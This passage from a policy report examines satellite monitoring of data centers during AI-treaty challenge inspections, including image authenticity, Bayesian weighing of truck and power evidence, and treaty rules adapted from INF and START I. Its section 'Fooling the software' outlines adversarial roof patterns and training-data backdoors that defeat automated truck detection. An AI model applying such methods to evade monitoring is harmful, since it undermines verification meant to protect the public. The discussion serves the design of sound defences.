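The US government is also these companies' largest customer, according to Militarnyi. If the suspected data center were in the United States, an inspectorate that bought images only from American companies would depend on firms with a strong reason to please the inspected state. The stated purpose of the 2026 restrictions was to protect troops and civilians, and there is no public evidence that a company has withheld images to obstruct an inspection. But *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) lists monitoring Iran's nuclear programme among the work that the restrictions could hinder. Victoria Samson of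 the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that no earlier restriction seemed to have covered such a large region.

Other suppliers soon filled much of the gap. European companies took on customers who had lost access to American images, according to SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. The BBC and the New York Times also turned to suppliers outside the United States. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese providers quickly offered images of the same places. An inspectorate should therefore have contracts in several countries, including some that are rivals of each other, since a Chinese company might be just as reluctant to photograph a Chinese data center. It could also place regular test orders and compare capture and delivery times, as Bellingcat did, to detect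 new delays before they affect an inspection.

### Is the picture genuine?

People can now use AI to alter or fabricate satellite images, as Scientific American points out. A requesting state might add a truck to an image, or an inspected state might dismiss a real truck as a forgery. The inspectorate can guard against both by getting the file directly from the satellite company and keeping a chain of custody, a record of who held the file, when, and what they did to it.

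The company can calculate a hash of the image file, a short string of characters that depends on every bit of the file, and sign it with a secret digital key. If anyone later changes a single pixel, the hash will no longer match. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the company signed the hash, so the company should sign it as soon as the image reaches the ground station. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) explains that analysts then have to correct the image's geometry and brightness and allow for cloud, shadow and snow. Those corrections change the file, so the inspectorate should keep the original and a record of each step.

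Inspectors should treat time stamps with the same care. Satellite companies usually give capture times in Coordinated Universal Time, while the guards at a gate probably write down local time. An analyst who is an hour off when converting between them could wrongly accuse a guard of missing a truck. Online maps can cause larger errors because they often join pictures from different dates.

Inspectors can partly check a time stamp from the shadows. A building of height h casts a shadow of length

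L = h / tan(e)

where e is the Sun's angle above the horizon. With the Sun at 40 degrees, a 15-metre hall casts a shadow of 17.9 metres. Ten minutes later on a spring morning, the Sun might be 1.7 degrees higher and the shadow about a metre shorter, or more than three pixels in a 30-centimetre image. Shadows are less good at exposing a false date, because the Sun follows almost the same path on 10 April as on 1 September. Analysts can also calculate whether the satellite was in range at the stated time and whether the buildings lean the right way for its position.

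None of these checks would catch a careful forger who added one truck, with the right shadow, to a genuine image. An image taken by a second satellite a minute later might reveal the forgery, but there usually won't be one. The inspectorate would have to rely mainly on having received the file from the company, not the requesting state.

A selection of genuine images can also mislead. A requesting state with a hundred images could hand over only the five that show the most activity. The inspectorate should ask the state for all of them, and ask the imagery company for a list of every image it collected of the site.

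The inspected state can also fake what appears in satellite images. Russia and Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden tanks as decoys, and Russia has painted the outlines of bombers on runways. A data center operator could use a simpler trick, sending empty trucks out of one gate to occupy the inspectors while staff drove circuit boards out of another.

### Fooling the software

Software that counts trucks gives each patch of an image a score for how much it resembles a truck, and reports the patches that score above a threshold. An attacker could print a pattern on a tarpaulin and lay it over the truck's roof to lower the score. To design the pattern δ, the attacker would search by computer for the one that minimises

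E[s(x, δ, t)]

where s is the score, x is the truck, and t is the viewing angle and light. The E means an average over many values of t, so that the pattern works in more than one picture.

The software's training data is another weak point. Someone who can tamper with it could add pictures of trucks that carry a small mark and label them as empty ground. The software would then work normally, except that it would classify trucks with that mark as empty ground. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) treats attacks on automated analysis as a threat to satellite monitoring, and its references include studies of both methods.

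These attacks probably matter less for one data center than for a whole country. At 30-centimetre resolution, a truck's roof is only about 53 pixels by 9, which leaves little room for a detailed pattern. The attacker would also need the inspectorate's software or something close to it. The Pittsburgh traffic study found that such software misses many trucks even when nobody is trying to fool it, so a person needs to look at every image anyway. That person would probably notice a strange pattern on a truck's roof.

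### How much a truck surge should count

Once inspectors trust an image, they can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far it should change their opinion. Suppose that, before looking at any images from the pre-arrival interval, they put the probability of a violation at 20 per cent, and that any violator would try to hide the evidence. Suppose also that satellites would record an unusual surge of trucks in 60 per cent of evasions and 10 per cent of innocent cases. These numbers are assumptions, since there are no past challenge inspections from which to estimate them. If a surge appears, then

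P(violation | surge) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.60

Of 100 such sites, 20 would be violators and 80 would be innocent. A surge would appear at 12 of the violating sites and eight of the innocent ones, so 12 of the 20 sites with a surge, or 60 per cent, would be violators.

Now suppose that meters also show a large drop in power, and that such a drop is twice as likely under evasion as in an innocent case. If the two signs are independent, the drop doubles the odds of evasion from 3 to 2 (60 per cent) to 3 to 1 (75 per cent).

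If there had been no surge, the probability would have fallen from 20 per cent only to 10:

P(violation | no surge) = (0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.10

A quiet dock is fairly weak evidence of innocence because we assume that eight of the 20 violators show no surge. Those eight might have used cars, changed the computing job without moving anything, or loaded their trucks between satellite passes.

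The answer depends heavily on the starting probability, which people are likely to disagree about.

| Probability before the images | After a surge | After a surge and a power drop, if independent | After no surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 39% | 2% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 92% | 31% |

The requesting state and the inspected state could therefore accept every image and still reach opposite conclusions. Inspectors should also avoid counting evidence twice. If they started at a probability of 20 per cent because of earlier pictures of trucks, they can't use the same pictures again to reach 60.

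The rate of surges at innocent sites matters too. If construction raised that rate to 35 per cent, a surge would increase the probability of evasion from 20 per cent to only 30. Poor satellite coverage makes the absence of a recorded surge less informative. Suppose satellites miss half of all surges, so that they record one in 30 per cent of evasions and 5 per cent of innocent cases. A recorded surge still raises the probability to 60 per cent, because the ratio between the two rates is unchanged, but the absence of one lowers it only to about 16 per cent. If cloud hides the site for the whole two days, the inspectors have learned nothing and should keep their estimate at 20 per cent.

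### When one cause explains both signs

The 75 per cent figure is probably too high, because the truck surge and the power drop are unlikely to be independent. An innocent company might keep prototypes of an unreleased chip in one hall. If it heard that inspectors were coming, it might shut the hall down and truck the prototypes away to protect its trade secrets, which would produce both signs.

After a truck surge, inspectors should compare how often evaders who move equipment also cut power with how often innocent operators who move equipment do so. In every case in the table, 40 per cent of all evaders and 20 per cent of all innocent operators cut power, so a power drop on its own is twice as likely under evasion. The cases differ only in how often power drops coincide with truck surges.

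| Overlap between the two signs | Evaders with a surge who also cut power | Innocent operators with a surge who also cut power | Probability of violation after both signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 40% | 20% | 75% |
| Strong in both groups | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Strong only among innocent operators | 40% | 60% | 50% |

In the middle row, the power drop adds no evidence beyond the trucks. In the bottom row, it makes a violation less likely than the trucks alone did. This is plausible because an evader who wanted the site to look normal would run a permitted job to keep power use up while the trucks were loading, and an honest company would have no reason to do so.

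Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. An inspectorate could learn something by having operators of ordinary data centers prepare for mock inspections. Until it has data from such exercises, it should count a surge and a power drop in the same hall as little more than one piece of evidence.

### Using the images at the site

A 75 per cent probability of a violation is far too low to accuse a government of breaking a treaty, because about one such accusation in four would be wrong. But inspectors need much less certainty to decide where to look first. If an image shows trucks at one dock in the middle of the night, they can start with the hall behind it, look for empty slots and fresh marks on the floor, and compare the serial numbers in the racks with the inventory. This might take a few hours, and it would be worth doing even if the probability of a violation were only 10 per cent.

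Inspectors can also use images to check the inspected state's exit log. Suppose one picture shows five trailers at the docks at 03:00 and another shows one at 07:00. At least four trailers left the docks between those times, so the log should show at least four exits unless the trailers are still on the site. Inspectors can look for them in the yard and under any roof large enough to hide one. More than four logged exits would still be consistent with the images, because other trucks could have come and gone in between.

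The inspectors should collect the log before they reveal what the images show. Otherwise the inspected state could add trucks that appear in the images and leave out any that the satellites missed. The inspectors should also not reveal which hours the satellites covered, and should ask for records of the whole period. For the hours before the log begins, they would have to ask for gate video, delivery bookings and security records that the operator keeps for its own purposes.

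An exit missing from the log would be a serious finding, but it could be a guard's mistake. A complete log would suggest that the state had recorded its traffic honestly. Neither would show what the trucks had carried, so inspectors would still need to find the cargo or the place it came from.

If the trucks went to another building, images might show where they were unloaded. The inspectors couldn't follow them there, because the Convention gives them access only to the site in the request. The requesting state would have to demand a second inspection, which would give the inspected state another period of notice. The requesting state should therefore order images of the second building and have satellites monitoring its docks before the new notification goes out.

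## What treaty rules would make overhead observation more useful?

Negotiators could fix some weaknesses of overhead monitoring because they come from treaty rules rather than from satellites. An image of a truck leaving a data center is hard to interpret partly because no rule forbids the truck from leaving. The INF Treaty and START I, nuclear treaties from the end of the Cold War, specified what each side had to leave in view of the other's satellites and what it could not move before inspectors arrived.

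Most of the precedents are nuclear because few other arms control treaties provide for verification. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification provisions, but only two major ones in other fields since the Second World War: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed. The United States and Russia have relied on national technical means for most of the information they need to verify their nuclear treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

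The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, gives satellites almost no role. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets a requesting state add any information it thinks necessary to its request, so it can attach images. Once inspectors have been sent, they can ask to see the site from the air, but the inspected state can refuse. The rules for challenge inspections don't forbid the state to put up a canopy, park its trucks under cover or move equipment.

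### Missiles on display

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XII, as reproduced in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using concealment that prevented those means from verifying compliance. It allowed ordinary cover during training and maintenance, including weather shelters for missiles.

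Each side could also ask the other to open a base for longer-range mobile missiles, which the treaty did not ban. Within six hours of the request, the other side had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move every missile, on its launcher, into the open. The missiles had to stay there until 12 hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year, for three years at most.

Under a similar rule in START I, a 1991 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, each side had to display mobile launchers and heavy bombers at the other's request, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and continue until 18 hours after the request. Each side could make up to seven requests a year, with no more than two for the same base.

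Both treaties therefore guaranteed at least six hours in which a satellite could count the missiles. With three usable images a day at random times, the chance of getting at least one in six hours is only about 53 per cent. But the requesting side could time its request so that a satellite would pass during the display.

A data center's racks can't be moved outside to be counted. START I also barred a side that had designated a base for inspection from requesting a display there until the inspectors had left. Copying the display rule unchanged would therefore not help in the period before inspectors arrive. The treaty's ban on concealment carries over more easily because it applied every day and needed no request.

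### Naming the site after inspectors land

The INF Treaty's inspection rules are more useful here than its displays. An inspecting party gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team was coming, but didn't say where it was going. For most inspections, it named the site between four and 24 hours after the team had landed. The inspected party had one hour from the time set for naming the site to stop removing missiles, launchers and related equipment from it. The inspectors had to be there within nine hours.

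| Rule | Chemical Weapons Convention | INF Treaty | START I |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the inspected state learns the site | At least 12 hours before the team's planned landing | 4 to 24 hours after landing, for most inspections | At the point of entry |
| Restriction on removing equipment before inspectors arrive | None | Within 1 hour of the time set for naming the site | Yes |
| Longest time from naming the site to the inspectors' arrival there | 48 hours, if the team lands on time after the shortest notice | 9 hours | Varied |
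| Display for satellites | None | Within 6 hours of a request, until hour 12 | Within 12 hours of a request, until hour 18 |

Applying the INF sequence to a data center would probably help more than any new satellite. In the earlier example of an operator with 10,000 illegal accelerators, the last of 14 trucks left 30 hours after notification, but only three had left after nine hours and none after one hour.

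The INF Treaty's inspectors visited sites on an agreed list. If a country had dozens of large data centers, notice of an inspection would reveal little about which one the team wanted to see. A government with one secret site would know at once that it was the target, and would have 16 hours plus the wait at the airport to clear it. An AI treaty would be safer if it also required regular inspections of declared sites, so that notice of a visit would not in itself be a warning.

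START I's rules for inspecting bomber bases included another one worth borrowing. Before the team set out, its escort had to give the location of each absent bomber that was still in the country, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*. If fewer than 70 per cent of the base's bombers would be there during the first 20 hours, the team could choose another base. A treaty could likewise require a data center's operator to list any missing racks, and their locations, while the inspectors were still at the airport. The operator would then find it harder to invent an explanation after seeing which empty slots the inspectors had found.

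### Which of these rules still apply

None of these nuclear rules now binds the United States and Russia. START I expired in December 2009, and the INF Treaty ended in August 2019. New START, which replaced START I, also had provisions on national technical means. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes them as part of a simpler and cheaper verification system. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

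The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention. It allows a state to base a request for an inspection on information from its national technical means, and forbids other states to interfere with those means. Once inspectors arrive, they have a right to fly over the inspection area for up to 12 hours in total, although the inspected state can restrict flights over sensitive places unrelated to the inspection. The treaty is not in force because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

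The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with cameras limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres, and any member can obtain the pictures. The United States withdrew under the first Trump administration (*Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, 2021), and Russia followed in 2021.

As written, neither treaty would cover the period before inspectors arrive. Under the test ban treaty, flights begin only after the inspectors arrive, which can be six days after the request. Open Skies requires at least 72 hours' notice before the aircraft reaches the country, so a plane requested when the country is notified of the inspection would land a day after inspectors had reached the data center.

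### What AI proposals say

The most detailed draft AI treaty is by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban the largest training runs and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a declared, monitored facility. The draft also provides for challenge inspections and for intelligence agencies to help find undeclared chips.

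Of the proposed treaty's rules, those on moving chips matter most for the period before inspectors arrive. A government would have to give the coalition's technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors observe the transfer. Broken chips would count as working ones until the body had certified their destruction. A government would also have to register the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in each cluster, and update the register at least every 90 days.

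Under these rules, an operator that removed accelerators the night after notification would be breaking the treaty even if its reason was innocent. Inspectors who found 2,500 empty slots would only need to check whether anyone had approved a transfer. A satellite image would still show only a closed truck, but inspectors could compare the image with the list of approved shipments. However, the rules make an exception for emergency transfers "undertaken for safety or security reasons", which the government may report afterwards, as soon as practicable. This is a weak point because a government that had just heard about an inspection might falsely claim an emergency.

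The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to travel to any cluster from at least one international airport within 12 hours. If the inspected state learned the site 12 hours before inspectors landed, and nobody disputed the perimeter, they could arrive 24 hours after notification. Naming the site when they landed would reduce the state's warning to 12 hours.

Some states would also object to the draft's aim of concentrating chips in fewer places, which Scher and colleagues want partly because it makes the chips easier to watch "and disable if necessary". They argue that a credible threat to disable data centers would deter violations. That may be true, but it also means a government would be right to worry about helping an enemy choose targets. Rules that let outsiders see more of a site will be harder to negotiate if the same treaty includes the possibility of attacking it.

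### A freight standstill from notification

Under a freight standstill, no truck could leave the site between notification and the inspectors' arrival. This would address the most serious gap in the Convention's rules, the two days in which an operator can lawfully send equipment away. It would also make satellite images much easier to use, because any truck on the exit road would be a breach, whatever it carried.

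In the earlier example, a surge of trucks raised the probability of a violation from 20 to 60 per cent. Suppose that with a standstill, satellites record trucks leaving in only 20 per cent of evasions and 1 per cent of innocent cases. A recorded departure would then raise the probability to

0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.83

A quiet road would lower the probability only to about 17 per cent, instead of 10 as before, because more evaders would have switched to methods that don't need trucks.

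The standstill should start immediately. The INF Treaty and New START both allowed an hour's delay, and American inspectors said that under New START this was often long enough for Russia to move mobile launchers out. In an hour, 40 people each removing one tray every ten minutes could take out 240 trays, which hold 960 accelerators, though loading them would take some of that time. The standstill would also have to cover all freight, because a satellite can't tell a truck full of trays from one full of packaging. The INF Treaty needed to restrict the movement of only the items it limited, since a missile is hard to mistake for anything else.

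A rule that trucks can't leave until the inspectors arrive would only modestly disrupt a finished data center. Deliveries could still come in, but the trucks and their drivers would have to wait. A site under construction might have to stop work, so its operator would want a separately fenced building area with its own gate. Ambulances and fire engines would need an exemption. Cars would be harder to deal with because they could carry accelerators out too. Guards could weigh cars or search their boots, but staff would resent it.

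A government might fear that a rival would demand inspections just to disrupt its work. An annual quota would limit this. The INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and later ten. A more serious objection is that a standstill would keep valuable equipment at a location known to an enemy. Iraq in 1997 and Iran in 2025 both said they were protecting equipment or material from attack.

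In an emergency, START I let each side disperse its missiles and bombers without limit and suspend many of its notifications. An AI treaty could allow emergency removal only if the state immediately reported the destination and accepted inspectors there. A government that expected to be bombed might refuse those terms, but the other members would know it had refused.

### Exit logs that start at once

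If the inspected state had to log exits from the site as soon as it was notified of the inspection, inspectors would have a record of the 24 hours for which the Convention requires no log, when most of the trucks in the example left. Analysts could then compare satellite images from that whole period with the log.

This would cost an operator very little if it already had cameras at its gates, as a large data center almost certainly would. But the inspected state would still be keeping the log. It could make later tampering detectable by sending the inspectorate a hash of the video every hour, without revealing what the video shows. The state could still point a camera the wrong way or send trucks through a gate without one.

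The INF Treaty had a more thorough arrangement at missile factories. At the Votkinsk plant in the Soviet Union, every vehicle large enough for the relevant missile had to leave through one gate, where resident American inspectors could weigh and measure it. The plant could have no more than two other exits, both with sensors. Vehicles too small or light to hold a missile could leave without further inspection. That threshold would miss circuit boards, which fit in a rucksack, but a single freight gate with sealed cameras and a weighbridge would suit a data center because it would record the trucks that leave between satellite passes.

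Governments would worry about what else the cameras recorded, such as the faces of staff or visits by military customers. The recordings could therefore stay sealed at the site, where inspectors could watch them only if somebody demanded an inspection.

### Loading areas without roofs

A satellite is far more likely to photograph a four-hour loading operation than a five-minute departure, but only if the loading happens outdoors. A treaty could forbid canopies and covered bays where trucks load, and require operators to leave a gap between the trailer and the building so that equipment has to cross open ground. Treaty parties could use satellites to check compliance months in advance, because a roof is much easier to see than a truck.

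START I set similar rules for sites. It limited each rail-mobile missile base to two rail entrances and no more shelters than trains. It also banned underground facilities that missile submarines could enter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises a comparable ban on putting data centers in bunkers or on submarines, but only as a question for research.

Operators would dislike open loading areas, because rain and dust can ruin equipment that costs millions of dollars. They could wrap it in waterproof covers, but analysts would then see only the shape of the load. Rebuilding existing docks would be expensive, so the rule would be easier to apply to new sites. A cheaper version would ban new roofs and require each departing truck to stop in a marked open bay for an hour. If satellites took images at random times, averaging one an hour, the chance of photographing a truck that complied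 would rise from 8 to 63 per cent. This would help confirm the exit log, but a driver hiding something could skip the bay and keep the chance of being photographed at 8 per cent.

Open docks would also let rivals count deliveries and estimate how quickly a site was growing. The number of chips would be less of a secret if the site had already declared them to an international body. A government could still object that images of its docks show an attacker when the halls are being filled and which ones matter most. Of the physical changes discussed here, open docks would require operators to give up the most, and the evidence will often remain ambiguous.

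### Power-meter records

If an operator had to keep power readings from every supply, including its own turbines and batteries, those records might reveal that it had stopped a forbidden training run, which none of these rules on vehicles would do. The requirement should apply all year, because inspectors need a baseline and an operator could otherwise delete earlier readings as soon as it heard that inspectors were coming.

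A thousand meters taking one eight-byte reading a second would produce about 0.7 gigabytes a day, which would cost almost nothing to store. Sealing the meters and having them sign their readings would cost more, but the operator would not have to change how it ran its computers. An unexplained gap in the records would be suspicious. A steady reading would still prove little, since the operator could have swapped one computing job for another.

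START I is a close precedent. It required each side to broadcast the technical measurements from its missile flight tests, and it banned jamming and, except in a limited number of tests, encryption. After each flight, the testing side also handed over tapes of the broadcast. New START kept a smaller exchange because the US Senate valued it for building confidence, although it was no longer needed for verification. According to *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, there were too few exchanges for the United States to use the data to improve its missile defences.

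A company would have similar concerns about its power records, because a competitor could use them to work out when it trained its models and how well it used its chips. An enemy could learn how long the site could run without the grid. To reduce both risks, inspectors could examine the readings for the relevant days on a computer at the site, compare them with the job records and leave with only their conclusions. Most governments should find this easier to accept than a standstill, and it would provide evidence that satellites can't collect.

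### Agreed overflights

A drone could circle the site from soon after notification and record every exit, day and night. It would fill the gaps between satellite passes, though bad weather could ground it. The operator would hardly notice the drone, but the inspected state would have to clear the airspace and might have to keep a drone ready near each large site.

An AI treaty would need to make the flights a right, because a state with something to hide would refuse the optional aerial access in the Convention. The treaty would also need to settle the route, height and sensors in advance, to avoid arguments like those Iraq had with the UN, and set the notice period at an hour or two.

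Governments would object strongly to drone flights near their data centers. A drone might also photograph an air base or record the signals of air-defence radars, and detailed pictures of transformers and cooling pipes would be useful to a saboteur. Limiting image resolution to 30 centimetres, as in the Open Skies Treaty, would partly address these objections, since anyone can already buy satellite images that sharp. The inspected state could also examine the drone before take-off, have an officer watch the pictures as they arrive, and receive a copy of them. If it still refused, sealed cameras on masts around the fence would monitor the gates almost as well and see much less of the surrounding country, but they couldn't follow a truck to its destination.

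### Images collected by the inspectorate

A treaty could give the inspectorate the money and the right to build its own archive of images, so that it wouldn't depend on images from the requesting state. At $1,000 an image, photographing each of 75 data centers weekly would cost about $3.9 million a year. Operators would pay nothing directly and would not have to change anything at their sites.

The older treaties would not protect an inspectorate's supply of commercial images. The INF Treaty and START I forbade each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, but a commercial image bought by an international body comes from neither side's own satellites. The treaties also would not have stopped the US government from asking Planet to withhold images of Iran in 2026. A treaty should therefore forbid members to legally require or informally ask companies to delay or refuse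 images that the inspectorate has ordered of a site under inspection. Members could demand an exception for military emergencies, but they might use it in the same crisis that had led to the inspection.

A state can't stop foreign satellites from passing overhead, so this rule would expose little that a well-equipped rival couldn't already see. The inspected state might still worry about who else could read the archive. Years of pictures would show when guards changed shifts and which power lines served which halls, and the list of image orders would reveal which sites the inspectorate suspected. START I kept site diagrams and exact coordinates out of public view, and the inspectorate could do the same with its archive. It could also order images of every declared site on a similar schedule, so that operators couldn't tell from a sudden rise in orders that inspectors were coming.
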